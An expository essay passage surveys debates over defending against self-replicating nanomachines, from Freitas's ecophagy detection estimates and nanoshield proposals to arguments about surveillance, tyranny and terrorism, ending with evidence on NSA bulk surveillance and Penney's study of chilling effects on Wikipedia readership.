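Freitas also imagined that replicators might multiply unseen in the ocean before coming ashore to attack life on land. Methane deposits in the seabed and carbon dioxide dissolved in seawater together contain far more carbon than the biosphere.

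He reasoned that oceanographers could recognise a warming of 1°C across the bottom 100 metres of water. If heat moved through the water only by conduction, this warming would take 0.005 watts per square metre. Over the whole seabed, that comes to about 2 × 10¹² watts, the output of roughly 20 million kilograms of replicators that copied themselves every 1,000 seconds. These replicators would have used less than a billionth of the available carbon.

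Freitas's threshold looks too low. He puts the heat that flows naturally out of the Earth at 0.05 watts per square metre, which is ten times as much but warms the bottom water by far less than 10°C because currents carry the heat away. Even if the true threshold is a hundred times higher, the replicators would become detectable at two billion kilograms, less than a millionth of the mass of life on Earth. It may be harder to put thermometers all over the ocean floor, which would be necessary because the replicators could start in one small patch.

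Airborne replicators would leave much less time. Freitas described "aerovores", solar-powered machines made almost entirely from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen taken from the atmosphere. Ultraviolet light would destroy the smallest ones, so he settled on a radius of 275 nanometres, including a graphite shield, and a copying time of about 2,750 seconds. The descendants of one machine would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and nearly all of it after two days. Instruments that measured sunlight would give about three and a half hours' warning.

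Better dust monitors might detect the aerovores when there were only a hundred-millionth as many. By Freitas's growth formula, that would allow about fourteen hours. But the monitors would have to pick out about five machines in a cubic metre of air that contains 20 million dust particles even in the quiet countryside, and nobody had built one that could.

Freitas proposed filtering the air with a net of tiny robots that could not copy themselves. Workers at a million sites, about one for each town, would each launch 88 kilograms of these robots. The net would cover the whole sky and filter the air as it sank, clearing the atmosphere in about 24 hours. Freitas also calculated how many aerovores might be inside the world's birds and insects, which would need quarantine. The net might arrive after the sky had gone dark, but by then the aerovores would have too little light to keep multiplying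 exponentially.

### Surveillance inside living things

Freitas thought malicious attacks would be harder to stop. An attacker could let replicators multiply quietly, then switch them all from copying themselves to destroying their surroundings. While the replicators were still multiplying, defenders would have several advantages. They could stockpile machines in advance, their machines would not have to copy themselves, and breaking a complicated machine is easier than building one. Once the destruction began, only the stockpile would be as useful as before. Freitas therefore called for "extensive surveillance by the defensive authorities" before that point.

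He gave two examples of how extensive the monitoring would be. About 10¹¹ microscopic monitors would circulate in a person's body and inspect every cell once a day. Another 10²¹ would visit every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth roughly once a year, using about 10 gigawatts of power. He calculated that these monitors would find a milligram of hostile machines in a large redwood tree within a tenth of a second.

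Unlike soil sampling, this system would put an authority's machines inside everybody. The machines might only need to detect hostile replicators, but whoever controlled them could presumably change what they detected.

### What Freitas recommended

Freitas's first policy proposal was an immediate international moratorium on "artificial life" experiments in non-biological hardware, by which he meant replicators that forage for themselves. He exempted biological work, which already had guidelines, and software simulations, which he considered essential preparation. The moratorium was much narrower than the relinquishment Joy proposed because it allowed research on nanofactories to continue.

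His second recommendation was "continuous comprehensive infrared surveillance of Earth's surface by geostationary satellites". The satellites would keep an inventory of the world's biomass and flag for investigation any hotspots that developed quickly and seemed artificial. He suggested extending existing or planned systems, such as NASA's Earth Observing System, and using conventional technology at first.

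The third was a long-term research programme on defences, including simulations of attacks, studies of measures and countermeasures, designs for global monitoring, ways to tell friendly machines from hostile ones, and eventually the defensive machines themselves. He also recommended starting a worldwide system of "comprehensive in situ ecosphere surveillance". This might track signs of replicator activity such as changes in greenhouse gases, photograph the surface at many wavelengths to find disguised activity, and sample land, sea and air to count nanorobots. He wanted the system to expand only as advances in molecular manufacturing warranted.

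Much of this monitoring would be useful for other purposes. Scientists already watch forests, fires and greenhouse gases from space, so little of the early work would be wasted if replicators turned out to be impossible.

The Foresight Institute concentrated on laboratories. Freitas and his colleague Ralph Merkle helped draft its guidelines in 1999 and 2000, and the guidelines appear in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They forbid replicators that can copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Under the guidelines, developers should make replicating systems that are traceable and generate audit trails, and should encrypt the systems' instructions so that any copying error scrambles them. A replicator might also depend on an artificial "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. Only responsible groups that have agreed to the rules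 should be given the means to develop the technology, though anyone could have safe products.

These rules could prevent accidents and help investigators identify which laboratory had lost a machine, but they were voluntary. Zyvex, where Freitas and Merkle worked, was the first company to endorse them. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safeguards for self-replicating machines, including encryption and defensive technologies. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

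### Finney's objections

Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, read Freitas's paper within weeks. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) thanked him for bringing hard numbers into a vague debate, but thought the numbers did not support his reassuring conclusion.

He called the 20-month scenario absurd. It assumes that replicators consuming the biosphere would work slowly enough to keep the temperature below the level at which climate scientists would notice them. People would notice the loss of New York without temperature measurements. This criticism partly supports Freitas, since it implies that detection would be easy, but it also implies that an attacker has no reason to go so slowly.

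Finney mainly disputed the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Drexler had given it for systems whose designers were not trying to save energy, and a designer who wanted to avoid detection would try hard to save it. Freitas's own figure for plants was 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix, and Drexler thought that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory. Freitas had already argued that early machines would probably waste energy, especially if they had to digest every kind of living matter. Finney answered that the conclusion would then apply only to immature technology.

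The table shows how much the length of the heat-limited period depends on this figure, by Freitas's calculations. In every case, the period is counted as twice the length of the last doubling.

| Heat released per kilogram of machine | Limit of 285 K (12°C) | Limit of 300 K (27°C) | Limit of 373 K (100°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megajoules | 3 years | 7 months | 23 days |
| 10 megajoules | 4 months | 23 days | 2 days |
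| 0.1 megajoules | 28 hours | 6 hours | 33 minutes |

Finney used the middle row to argue that seven months could shrink to about three weeks. He also mentioned that Drexler's optimum might let replicators finish in as little as 76 seconds. That was unfair, because Freitas had calculated the 76 seconds by assuming a copying time of one second and ignoring heat.

All the periods in the table are probably too long, for a reason that Finney did not mention. The figure of 100 megajoules is for each kilogram of finished machine, but Freitas multiplied it by the mass of the whole biosphere, even though he had said the machines could weigh at most 23% as much. He also assigned all that heat to the last doubling, which produces only half the machines. Counting only the machines that could exist gives a total of about 1.2 × 10²³ joules, close to what Freitas thought the entire biosphere would release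 if it burned. With a limit of 300 K, the Earth could shed that heat in less than four weeks. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, it would take less than three days. Satellites could detect the heat just as easily, but defenders would have much less time to respond.

Finney also objected that Freitas treated detection as difficult and defence as fairly easy, when most people who had discussed the problem thought the opposite. Freitas imagined defenders that could enter and inspect every cell on the planet, but attackers that could not even match the efficiency of green plants. Finney thought that replicators could have destroyed the world ten times over before anyone built such a defence. This is his most damaging criticism, because detecting a hotspot by satellite is of little use if nobody can stop the replicators causing it.

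### Joy's complaint and the nanoshield

Joy also objected to a shield against ecophagy, writing in the summer of 2000 that it seemed "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy it. He had already warned in *Wired* that such a shield could attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect, much like an autoimmune disease.

Freitas and Merkle replied in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that a ban would fail, as Drexler had argued, and would mainly slow down the responsible groups working on defences. As a result, they said, nothing would stop an offensive system when somebody eventually built one. They quoted the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who blamed a British act of 1875 against private experiments with explosives and rockets for German missiles hitting London rather than British missiles hitting Germany. The example is weak because the act did not stop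 the British government from building rockets.

Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, repeated the reply and compared his approach to the regulation of drugs and fireworks, where governments ban the most dangerous kinds, license others and leave the safest almost alone. He conceded that some people would break the rules, and recommended dealing with them through more monitoring and defences placed in advance.

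This reply shows that having no shield could be dangerous, but Joy's complaint was that the shield itself would be dangerous, and both may be true. Freitas had partly addressed this complaint by recommending defensive machines that ideally could not copy themselves, so they could not multiply out of control. They would still destroy whatever their instructions classed as hostile, and an error or a hijacker could make them attack something else. Joy had softened by late 2003, when he spoke of giving "the good guys a head start", but that was not an endorsement of the shield.

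In 2006 Freitas and Michael Vassar wrote a "NanoShield" proposal for the Lifeboat Foundation, a private group concerned with threats to human survival. It was partly a response to Drexler's warning and Freitas's calculations. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) announced an effort to carry out the proposal, but the foundation's spokesman said it would not soon pay for laser platforms in orbit or curtains of "utility fog", an imagined material made of tiny linked robots. The fund's first goal was to pay for a theoretical study by Freitas, budgeted at $30,000 over two years.

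The study would examine whether free-living replicators could work at all. Freitas wrote in *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of “Thermal Censorship”* that diamond-building reactions were very reliable in his simulations at about 80 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, but that at room temperature competing reactions might put atoms in the wrong place. One such error could ruin a part, and a microscopic replicator would have no room for spare production lines or for checks at every step. If the errors were common enough, replicators made of diamond could not reproduce outdoors. He called this possibility "thermal censorship" and said the evidence for it was only a hint.

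A desktop nanofactory would not have this problem because it could contain a small refrigerator. If Freitas's suspicion was right, the replicators his satellites were meant to detect might be impossible, while a factory in someone's home could still make weapons.

### Weapons that give off little heat

Freitas's example of an attack on a person shows how little there might be to detect. He calculated that five trillion microscopic machines inside someone's body could kill in one second by drilling through tissue. On his assumptions, they would weigh about 42 grams and carry roughly as much energy as six grams of sugar. A nanofactory that released 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram of product would give off about 4 megajoules in making them, as much as a one-kilowatt electric heater does in seventy minutes, whereas the seabed replicators become detectable at two trillion watts.

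Such a swarm would not need to copy itself or consume material from the environment, so Freitas's satellites and samplers would probably miss it. The monitors inside the body might catch it, but they would do nothing against a small armed drone or a cheap missile.

The Lifeboat Foundation had a separate programme for this gap, *SecurityPreserver*, which was intended to warn of attacks with nanoweapons, germs or nuclear bombs before anyone had finished designing or planning them. The foundation acknowledged that perfect defences would make such warnings unnecessary, but it did not expect its defences to be perfect. The programme would have to watch people who might be planning an attack, a prospect Freitas considered in an essay on freedom and terrorism.

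## 2006 to 2009: Watching people, and the danger of tyranny

In his 2006 essay *What Price Freedom?*, Freitas turned from watching the environment to watching people. Satellites and soil samplers would probably miss a weapon built at home, so the authorities would have to watch the builder. Freitas asked what would happen to people who had good reasons to fight their government.

His argument has five steps:

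1. A permanent record of what everyone does would deter most criminals, because they would expect to be caught.
2. It would not deter attackers who are ready to die, so the authorities would have to monitor people as they act and stop them in time.
3. Monitoring that could stop terrorists could also stop people resisting a tyrant.
4. No defence could reliably tell terrorists from freedom fighters.
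5. A society that wants to be able to resist tyranny may therefore have to put up with some terrorism.

### The alibi archive

Freitas took the idea of a permanent record from Robert Sawyer, a Canadian science-fiction writer. Sawyer (2002) called the record the "Alibi Archives" in *Privacy*, a magazine essay timed for the release of his novel *Hominids*. He described the essay as deliberately provocative and said he did not agree with all of it.

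Everyone would carry an implant that constantly sent its position to a central archive. Sawyer then added the wearer's vital signs, so an ambulance could set out automatically after a heart attack, and finally a tiny camera and microphone. Each person would have a "black box" in the archive with a recording of their whole life. The implant would also serve as an identity card and wallet. Sawyer expected people in peaceful democracies to buy implants for convenience at first, but thought everyone might eventually have to get one.

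The archive would deter crime because the attacker could not reach the victim's recording. If the victim could not identify the attacker, computers could search the archive to find out who had been at the scene at the time of the attack. Sawyer asked who would commit assault or murder under those conditions.

He promised that only the owners could view their recordings unless a court ordered otherwise, though the family or the police could open the box of someone who disappeared. But identifying who was standing next to a victim would require computers to search the whereabouts of people not named in any court order, so the archive's privacy would depend on its operators limiting their searches.

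Schneier, the security expert who had criticised Brin, disagreed with most of Sawyer's essay but never forgot its opening, in which Sawyer says he always signs guest registers at tourist attractions in case he needs an alibi. In *Robert Sawyer's Alibis*, Schneier reported that he now signs them too, as "Robert J. Sawyer, Toronto, ON". As the joke illustrates, a record is a good alibi only if nobody can forge it, and a person with a nanofactory would be unusually well equipped to make a false implant.

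### From recording people to stopping them

Freitas accepted that an alibi archive would deter ordinary criminals but not suicidal attackers. Stopping them seems to require active monitoring, in which computers examine the recordings as they arrive and somebody intervenes before the attack.

Sawyer had already accepted a limited version of this. He saw no drawback in a police computer noticing that his neighbour had bought everything needed for a pipe bomb and booked a one-way flight to Tahiti. That case is easy because the purchases are suspicious together. Someone with a nanofactory would buy nothing more unusual than gas and electricity, so the computers would have to recognise a weapon from the design on the screen or the person's hand movements.

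An archive and an active monitoring system could use the same implants. A government that had installed them to investigate past crimes could start watching people in real time by changing the software at its end, and citizens might not be able to tell.

### Terrorists and freedom fighters

Freitas's main worry was that active monitoring would disable legitimate resistance. People who want to overthrow a dictator also meet in secret and collect weapons, so a system that stops every violent conspiracy would stop them too.

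Sawyer had dismissed this worry. He argued that oppressive regimes were crumbling worldwide and that most governments now had so many checks and balances that nobody needed to overthrow them by force. In his view, a society that protects the right to plot against elected authorities is bound to have terrorists. He also credited the internet with preventing the Chinese government from covering up the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square, although hardly anyone in China had internet access then.

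The fall of earlier dictatorships is weak evidence that one able to watch every citizen all the time would also fall. East Germany is a partial counterexample, since its secret police kept files on millions of people and the state still collapsed. But it collapsed partly because its officials did not use force against the crowds. A system that disabled conspirators automatically would not need officers who were willing to act.

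The problem would disappear if the defence could tell terrorists from freedom fighters. Freitas doubted that it could do so by their goals, methods or intentions.

Goals are a poor way to tell the two groups apart, because both may want to bring down a government that they consider a tyranny and that does not consider itself one. Whoever programmed the monitors would have to decide in advance whether the government was a tyranny, and a tyrant would not program them to classify his own government that way.

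Terrorists and people resisting a tyrant also use some of the same methods. The German officers who tried to kill Hitler with a bomb in July 1944 killed four other people instead. A monitor that looked only at their actions would have classed the bombing as a terrorist attack.

Intentions might separate the two better, since one bomber may want to restore elections and another to massacre a minority. But cameras cannot record intentions, so the system would need what Freitas called a "transparent mind", meaning that it could inspect thoughts as well as actions. This goes far beyond Brin's transparent society. A tyrant could use such a system to find opponents who had not yet spoken to anyone. It would also pick up many violent thoughts that people never act on.

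### Whether some terrorism is an acceptable price

Freitas tentatively concluded that people may have to accept some terrorism to remain able to resist tyranny. They already accept similar tradeoffs, such as allowing cars and kitchen knives even though some drivers and knife owners will kill. A society can survive those deaths, but Freitas conceded that an attack with molecular manufacturing could end humanity, which would leave nobody to enjoy the freedom.

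The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how likely such an attack is. If leaving people unwatched meant a 1% risk of extinction every year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century. If the annual risk were 0.01%, that chance would be 99%. Nobody has good grounds for choosing either figure. Many people might accept the smaller risk to avoid a permanent dictatorship, but accepting the larger one is very hard to defend.

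How long the tyranny would last also matters. Past tyrannies have ended, often when the dictator died or lost a war, but a world government with active monitoring might become so secure that it lasted indefinitely, an outcome called lock-in. That would also be a permanent loss, though its subjects would at least be alive and might one day find a way out.

Freitas's bargain is worth making only if armed resistance would have a chance of succeeding. If Drexler was right that a state with replicators and advanced AI could defeat a whole population of fighters, leaving people unwatched would preserve the danger from terrorists without helping rebels much. Rebels with their own nanofactories might do better, but then both sides in a civil war could make weapons of mass destruction.

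Part of the dilemma may be avoidable. Rebels might need rifles, drones and secret radios, but they have no legitimate use for a replicator that eats the biosphere, because it would kill the people they were trying to free. A defence that stopped only weapons of this kind, whoever made them, would not have to judge anybody's motives. The hard part would be finding such a weapon in a private home without seeing everything else there. The Foresight Institute later worked on a version of this idea.

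### Police, soldiers and vigilantes

Tom Cowper, an American police officer who studied the future of his profession, considered the problem from the police's perspective in *Molecular Manufacturing and 21st Century Policing* (2006). He imagined a world in which many people owned nanofactories, making drones, robots, biometric scanners and surveillance devices much more widely available. He asked whether anyone could safely give the police so much power, but he thought that restricting the police would not be enough to protect civil liberties.

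His reason was that frightened people demand protection, and if the police do not provide it, someone else will. In 2006 private groups such as the Minutemen and the American Border Patrol were patrolling the US-Mexico border with camera drones, which the police were not using. After September 2001 the Pentagon had created Northern Command, which Cowper described as the first American strategic command with a mainly domestic mission. Security companies had taken on work against terrorism and identity theft that local police could not do.

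Cowper trusted these groups less than the police. Soldiers train to defeat enemies on a battlefield, companies are loyal to whoever pays them, and vigilantes care about their own safety and people like themselves. He wrote that only the civil police swear to uphold everyone's liberties. He still expected all of them to play a part in future security, and proposed a "collaborative policing network" of citizens, agencies and forces to replace the old hierarchies.

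Cowper's point about fear is a serious problem for Freitas. A society might agree in advance to tolerate some terrorism for the sake of freedom, then change its mind after the first large attack. Without a plan for that, it might hand security over to the army or to armed volunteers.

Cowper's network is much less convincing. He did not explain who could see its data, who would overrule a member that abused its position, or where a citizen could complain. Linking vigilantes and security companies to the police could give these groups police information without the duties of police officers. An oath also doesn't protect anyone when the government itself ignores the law, which is what Freitas feared.

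### A regulator for the whole world

A country that watched its own citizens perfectly could still be attacked from a laboratory abroad. In 2007, Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, therefore proposed a worldwide regulator with agencies capable of surveillance in every country. Governments that refused to comply would face penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force.

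Hughes expected this surveillance to be more invasive than anything the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had attempted. He admitted that people could always deceive inspectors, and that even a right to inspect any place at any time was becoming less useful as laboratories shrank. He thought the regulator would need highly automated systems with global reach, such as Freitas's heat-sensing satellites.

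Other systems would keep track of materials, machines and researchers. Laboratories would account for their specimens and vet their staff. Hughes took up a 2005 proposal by the Harvard biologist George Church for machines that synthesise DNA. Manufacturers would fit each machine with an electronic locator, program it to refuse to make dangerous pathogens, sell it only to an approved laboratory and register it with an international authority. Nanofactories would have built-in locks, and only vetted engineers would have access to their source code.

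Hughes also wanted intelligence agencies to monitor scientific publications for researchers whose work might lead to a threat, and censors to review some papers before publication. He noted that people who disagreed about much else supported this idea. In 2005, for example, Joy and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a strong opponent of relinquishment, had jointly condemned the online publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome.

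Hughes did not think all this required an authoritarian state. He thought the main threats came from secret military programmes and from groups hiding in closed regimes. Trade unions and campaigners in a democracy can investigate a suspicious laboratory or an unexplained illness, whereas people in a dictatorship may not dare to mention it. The secret Soviet germ-weapons programme supports his view. But Aum Shinrikyo made its sarin in democratic Japan, so an open society can also miss a dangerous group. Censoring scientific papers would remove some of the openness Hughes relied on.

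Enforcement would be even harder. If a dangerous laboratory can fit in a trailer, one government can accuse another of having one, and the accused cannot prove otherwise. Hughes mentioned the Bush administration's claim that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories. The claim turned out to be a fabrication, but he thought such laboratories had been possible. The episode is at least as good a warning that a regulator able to call for military force might do so by mistake, or because a powerful member wanted a war for other reasons.

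Hughes wanted the regulator to be in place before the threats emerged. Almost twenty years later, governments have not created such a regulator for molecular manufacturing, and nanofactories still do not exist.

Brin also relied on openness in *Singularities and Nightmares* (2006), which discussed nanotechnology and other powerful technologies. The futures he considered included the destruction of civilisation and a retreat into tradition. He doubted that Joy's relinquishment would work because the research would continue in secret, where critics could not catch its mistakes. This is a good argument against secret laboratories. He recommended anticipation (imagining failures in advance) and resilience (building systems that can cope with failures nobody imagined), though resilience helps only if some people survive the failure.

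### Drexler's prediction

In early 2007, Siegel interviewed Drexler for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in *The stealth threat* (Siegel, 2007). Siegel asked him about a miniature arms race, how scientists and companies could prevent others from exploiting manufacturing processes, and which threats the public should worry about. The magazine said in its introduction that new technology might help to fight terrorism and prevent wars, but that some of it might become "the tiny engines that rule our lives".

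Drexler put the point more bluntly on his website, where he called it "nonsense" that people face an unending struggle against terrorism, because advancing technologies would eventually make terrorism easy to suppress. He continued, "The great struggle will be to keep this power from suppressing too much more." Lewis (2009), who quoted these remarks in an article on the ethics of self-replicating technology, took Drexler to mean that governments would use surveillance and defence systems against other kinds of dissent.

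If Drexler was right, terrorists with nanoweapons would be an easier problem than governments, contrary to the usual worry. His prediction has some basis, because factories that could make weapons cheaply could also make sensors cheaply, and governments could afford many more of both than a small group could. But the passage gives no evidence that the sensors would find every weapon, and a single missed weapon could be enough to cause a disaster. Drexler's active shield was still only an idea after twenty years.

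Drexler also thought nanoweapons themselves were dangerous. In *Why care about nanotechnology?*, he wrote that the danger was "hostile forces" using desktop factories to make new and decisively powerful weapons, and that only vigorous research could produce a stable defence. The two statements are compatible if by hostile forces he meant mainly states. A government could then suppress terrorists at home and still face a rival government with the same factories.

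Freitas and Drexler both feared what a government would do with the power to stop terrorists. Freitas's conclusion implies leaving some activities unwatched, while Drexler expected the power to exist and wanted to restrain its use. That restraint would require courts and legislatures strong enough to resist the people who held the power.

Predictions about this technology deserve some caution. In 2007, the *Bulletin* moved its clock to five minutes to midnight and warned of, among other things, highly destructive insect-sized missiles. The Lifeboat Foundation's *The Bulletin of Atomic Scientists Displays Gaps in Nanotechnology Understanding* replied that no explosive could pack enough energy into such a small space, and that the greater danger was the number and quality of full-sized weapons. The same post said that microscopic killing machines would "definitely" become a risk between 2015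 and 2020. One reader rightly doubted that claim and stopped following the blog because of it.

### Sensors that detect weapons and ignore people

The Foresight Institute wanted ordinary people to run the defences. In a letter after the attacks of September 2001, it praised the passengers of the fourth hijacked plane, who had learned what was happening, made a plan together and acted on it within two hours of the start of the attacks. The institute compared this to open-source software, whose programmers publish their code so that anyone can inspect and improve it. It hoped for a similar "bottom-up" defence against the abuse of nanotechnology. But the passengers knew what to do because other planes had already hit their targets, and nobody could learn in this way from a first attack that killed everyone.

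Christine Peterson, Drexler's co-author on *Unbounding the Future* and by then the institute's president, turned the idea into a project. Route Fifty's *Privacy and sensor networks* (2008) reported that she warned open-source programmers at a Portland conference that cheap, networked sensors would soon surround people. Industry was close to building sensors that could detect a single molecule. The institute launched its Open Source Sensing project soon afterwards. Peterson explained in CIOL's *open source sensing initiative launched* that she wanted to influence the technology before it became widespread.

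The central idea was to build sensors that could detect dangerous materials but not track people. Peterson (2009) proposed devices with public hardware and software that would respond only to "actual materials of concern". The devices would not record where anyone was or what anyone did, and they would ignore substances such as recreational drugs. Because the designs would be public, anyone with the right skills could check what a sensor could detect. The project also planned to develop standards for handling the data, according to the P2P Foundation's *Open Source Sensing Initiative*.

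Control would be local. A notice for one of Peterson's talks, on the events site Upcoming, described checks for specific weapons that could directly affect the neighbours. People would so have a right to know whether the house next door contained something that could kill them, but not to know anything else about the house. This resembles what later writers called structured transparency, which means using rules to release only the information needed for a particular decision.

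The public could inspect the sensors without learning about the people near them. In a 2010 talk, Peterson compared the problem to electronic voting, which she thought the United States had handled badly. The public should be able to examine a voting machine's hardware and software, but nobody should be able to look up how John Smith voted. A sensor could similarly report a dangerous substance and either keep all other data private or delete it.

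This answers part of Freitas's objection. A sensor that responded only to nerve gas or plutonium could not be used to stop a labor strike, a secret newspaper or even an uprising armed with rifles. Using it would not require anyone to decide whether the people in the house were terrorists or freedom fighters.

A tyrant could still add explosives or printing ink to the list of dangerous materials. Public designs would help people notice the change, provided they could check that the sensor on the wall matched the published design, but noticing it would not necessarily prevent it. Brad Templeton, chairman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American group that defends civil liberties online, supported the project because he believed people have to watch governments as well. In OStatic's *Open Source Sensing Initiative Eyes How Sensors Affect Privacy and More* (2009), he recommended learning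 from open-source methods, though he had acknowledged at the launch that no easy solution stood out.

Nanoweapons would be especially hard to detect in this way. Nerve gas and plutonium have known chemical or radioactive signatures, but a small drone made mostly of carbon might have no distinctive signature. A sensor could detect the nanofactory instead, but if nanofactories were legal and common, finding one would not prove that anyone was making weapons. The sensor would have to detect what the factory was making, which would mean monitoring what people do.

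False alarms would be another problem. If a hundred million homes each had a sensor that gave a false alarm only once in a million days, there would still be about a hundred false alarms every day. Somebody would have to search those homes, and neighbours might act like Cowper's vigilantes and break in before the police arrived.

Peterson claimed that open-source defences would probably be the only ones able to keep up with fast-moving weapons, because open-source software was quicker to deal with computer viruses. The comparison is limited because a programmer can send a fix to millions of computers in minutes, while somebody has to manufacture and install a new sensor. Attackers could also read the published designs, as with the active shield.

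The project seems to have faded away without producing a working network. In *open source security for nanotechnology*, an announcement of a conference session with Schneier, Peterson asked how to extend open-source principles to the physical world and said it was up to the audience to find out. In 2010 she was still presenting open-source sensing as something to try. By then cheap sensors were spreading quickly in smartphones, most of which could record where their owners went.

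## From 2001: What mass surveillance programmes achieved and cost

When Freitas and Peterson wrote, the public knew little about how much governments already collected. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about several large surveillance programmes, some of which dated from the months after the attacks of September 2001. Most proposals to watch whole populations assume that mass monitoring would find the rare person planning an attack, and that governments would use it for little else. Studies of the effects of the NSA programmes, of the informers of East Germany's secret police and of the police databases of western China help to assess both assumptions.

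### Telephone records and unknown plotters

One NSA programme collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk and kept them for five years. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Analysts started from a "seed" number linked to a suspected terrorist, looked up the numbers that had been in contact with it, and then looked up those numbers' contacts. In 2012 they used around 300 seeds.

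The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined the programme after the leak. Its chairman described it to Congress as an independent agency responsible for balancing counterterrorism with civil liberties (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). The Board's members received classified briefings, and in January 2014 they reported that they could identify no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. They also found that the programme had never directly contributed to the discovery of an unknown plot, according to Free Government Information, a website about public documents. Two of the five members dissented from the report.

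A panel appointed by President Obama had reached a similar view a month earlier. It said the records had not been essential to preventing attacks, and that investigators could readily have obtained what they needed by ordering particular records in the usual way.

Obama had claimed that surveillance had averted "at least 50 threats", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA snooping didn't make America much safer, report says*. Researchers at the New America Foundation, a think tank, tested such claims against the cases of 225 people recruited or inspired by al-Qaeda or similar groups and charged with terrorism in the United States since September 2001. They found that most of the investigations had begun with traditional methods, such as informants, tips from the local community or targeted intelligence operations, and that the NSA's bulk programmes had contributed very little.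 After the leak, the government had declassified four cases that seemed to show the programmes' value. PBS's *NSA surveillance doesn't stop terrorism, report claims* (2014) reported that the researchers also found the claims about these cases "overblown and even misleading".

A reviewer for Lawfare, a website on national security law, called the New America report "fatally flawed". Its sample does have gaps. Prosecutions in the United States leave out plots that the authorities broke up abroad and suspects whom they deported or only watched, and court files may not mention secret sources. The Board's finding is harder to dismiss because its members saw classified material. A defender of the programme could still argue that the records helped investigators rule out accomplices, a benefit that a count of foiled plots would miss.

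In July 2014 the Board took a more favourable view of another NSA programme, which collected the calls and emails of particular foreigners abroad. That programme also gathered a great deal of information, but analysts had to choose whom to target.

The phone programme was a poor test of whether mass surveillance can find plotters who are not already under suspicion. The NSA stored the call records of millions of people but searched outwards from those it already suspected. It would have missed a plotter with no phone link to those suspects, however many records it held.

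### How the programme outgrew its law

The legal basis for the phone programme was Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress wrote to let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The NSA used it to collect the records of millions of people before anyone had opened an investigation into them. The Board concluded that the programme bore "almost no resemblance" to what the law described. The court that oversees American intelligence gathering had nevertheless approved it in secret.

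The Board saw no evidence of bad faith or misconduct. The agency had broken some of the court's rules, but the Board and the court both blamed the programme's technical complexity and vast scope. The Board found that well-meaning officials had stretched a power a long way while still using it against terrorism. It did not find anything like the turnkey totalitarianism that critics of such databases often warn about, in which a later ruler turns a system built for limited use to total control.

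The Board recommended that the government end the programme. A year later, its follow-up listed that recommendation as "not implemented" (Common Dreams, 2015), although members of Congress had proposed a bill. Congress ended the bulk collection later in 2015. American institutions were therefore able to correct the programme, but only after it had run for more than a decade and a contractor had broken the law to tell the public about it.

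### Reading about terrorism after Snowden

People who think the government is watching may avoid legal activities. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. It is hard to measure because researchers have to estimate what people would otherwise have done. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for one by examining how many people read about terrorism on Wikipedia.

Penney, a legal scholar, started with a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He found 48 matching articles in the English Wikipedia, including those on dirty bombs, suicide attacks and nuclear enrichment. To check that the topics were sensitive, he asked 415 internet users to rate them. One question was how likely they would be to avoid a topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to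 5 (very likely), which was higher than their other ratings but below the middle of the scale.

He then counted the monthly views of these articles from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in all. The monthly average fell from 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of 19%. An average can fall for many reasons, so Penney also fitted a straight line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after:

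Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃s

Y is the number of views in a month, and t is the number of months since the start of the data. D is 0 before the disclosures and 1 after them, and s is the number of months since they began. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the monthly trend before the disclosures, β₂ is the immediate change in views in June 2013, and β₃ is the change in the trend from then on. A short-lived scare should show up in β₂, while a lasting chilling effect should show up in both β₂ and β₃.

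The results depend on which articles are in the sample:

| Articles | Sudden change, June 2013 | Monthly trend before | Monthly trend after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | −995,000 | +47,000 | +12,000 |
| 47, without "Hamas" | −694,000 | +41,000 | −26,000 |
| 30 of the most sensitive | −226,000 | +26,000 | −12,000 |
| Whole English Wikipedia | −1.5 billion | +114 million | +67 million |

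The changes in trend in the first and last rows are not statistically significant. Penney had a good reason to remove the article on Hamas, since wars in Gaza had sharply increased its traffic in November 2012 and July 2014. But the long-term decline appears only when that article is excluded.

Without that article, the sudden drop was about 24% of May 2013 views. Views of the whole English Wikipedia fell by 15% at the same time. Penney argued that this still left a drop of about 10% attributable to the disclosures. That was twice the 5% fall that Marthews and Tucker had earlier found in Google searches for sensitive terms.

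The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) pointed out that Penney's figures for the terrorism articles covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were gradually moving to phones. His figures for the whole of Wikipedia covered all devices, so the move to phones would have lowered only the terrorism figures, which makes the subtraction less reliable. The move probably can't explain a sudden drop in one month, but it could explain some of the later decline.

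Penney also compared the terrorism articles with 25 articles on domestic security, mostly about government agencies, which he expected to worry readers less. Page views for these articles did not drop significantly. When he removed two articles with unusual spikes, he found a significant drop, but it was no longer significant after he corrected for each month's figure tending to resemble the previous month's. He acknowledged that he had no true control group and that people might have read the same information on other sites.

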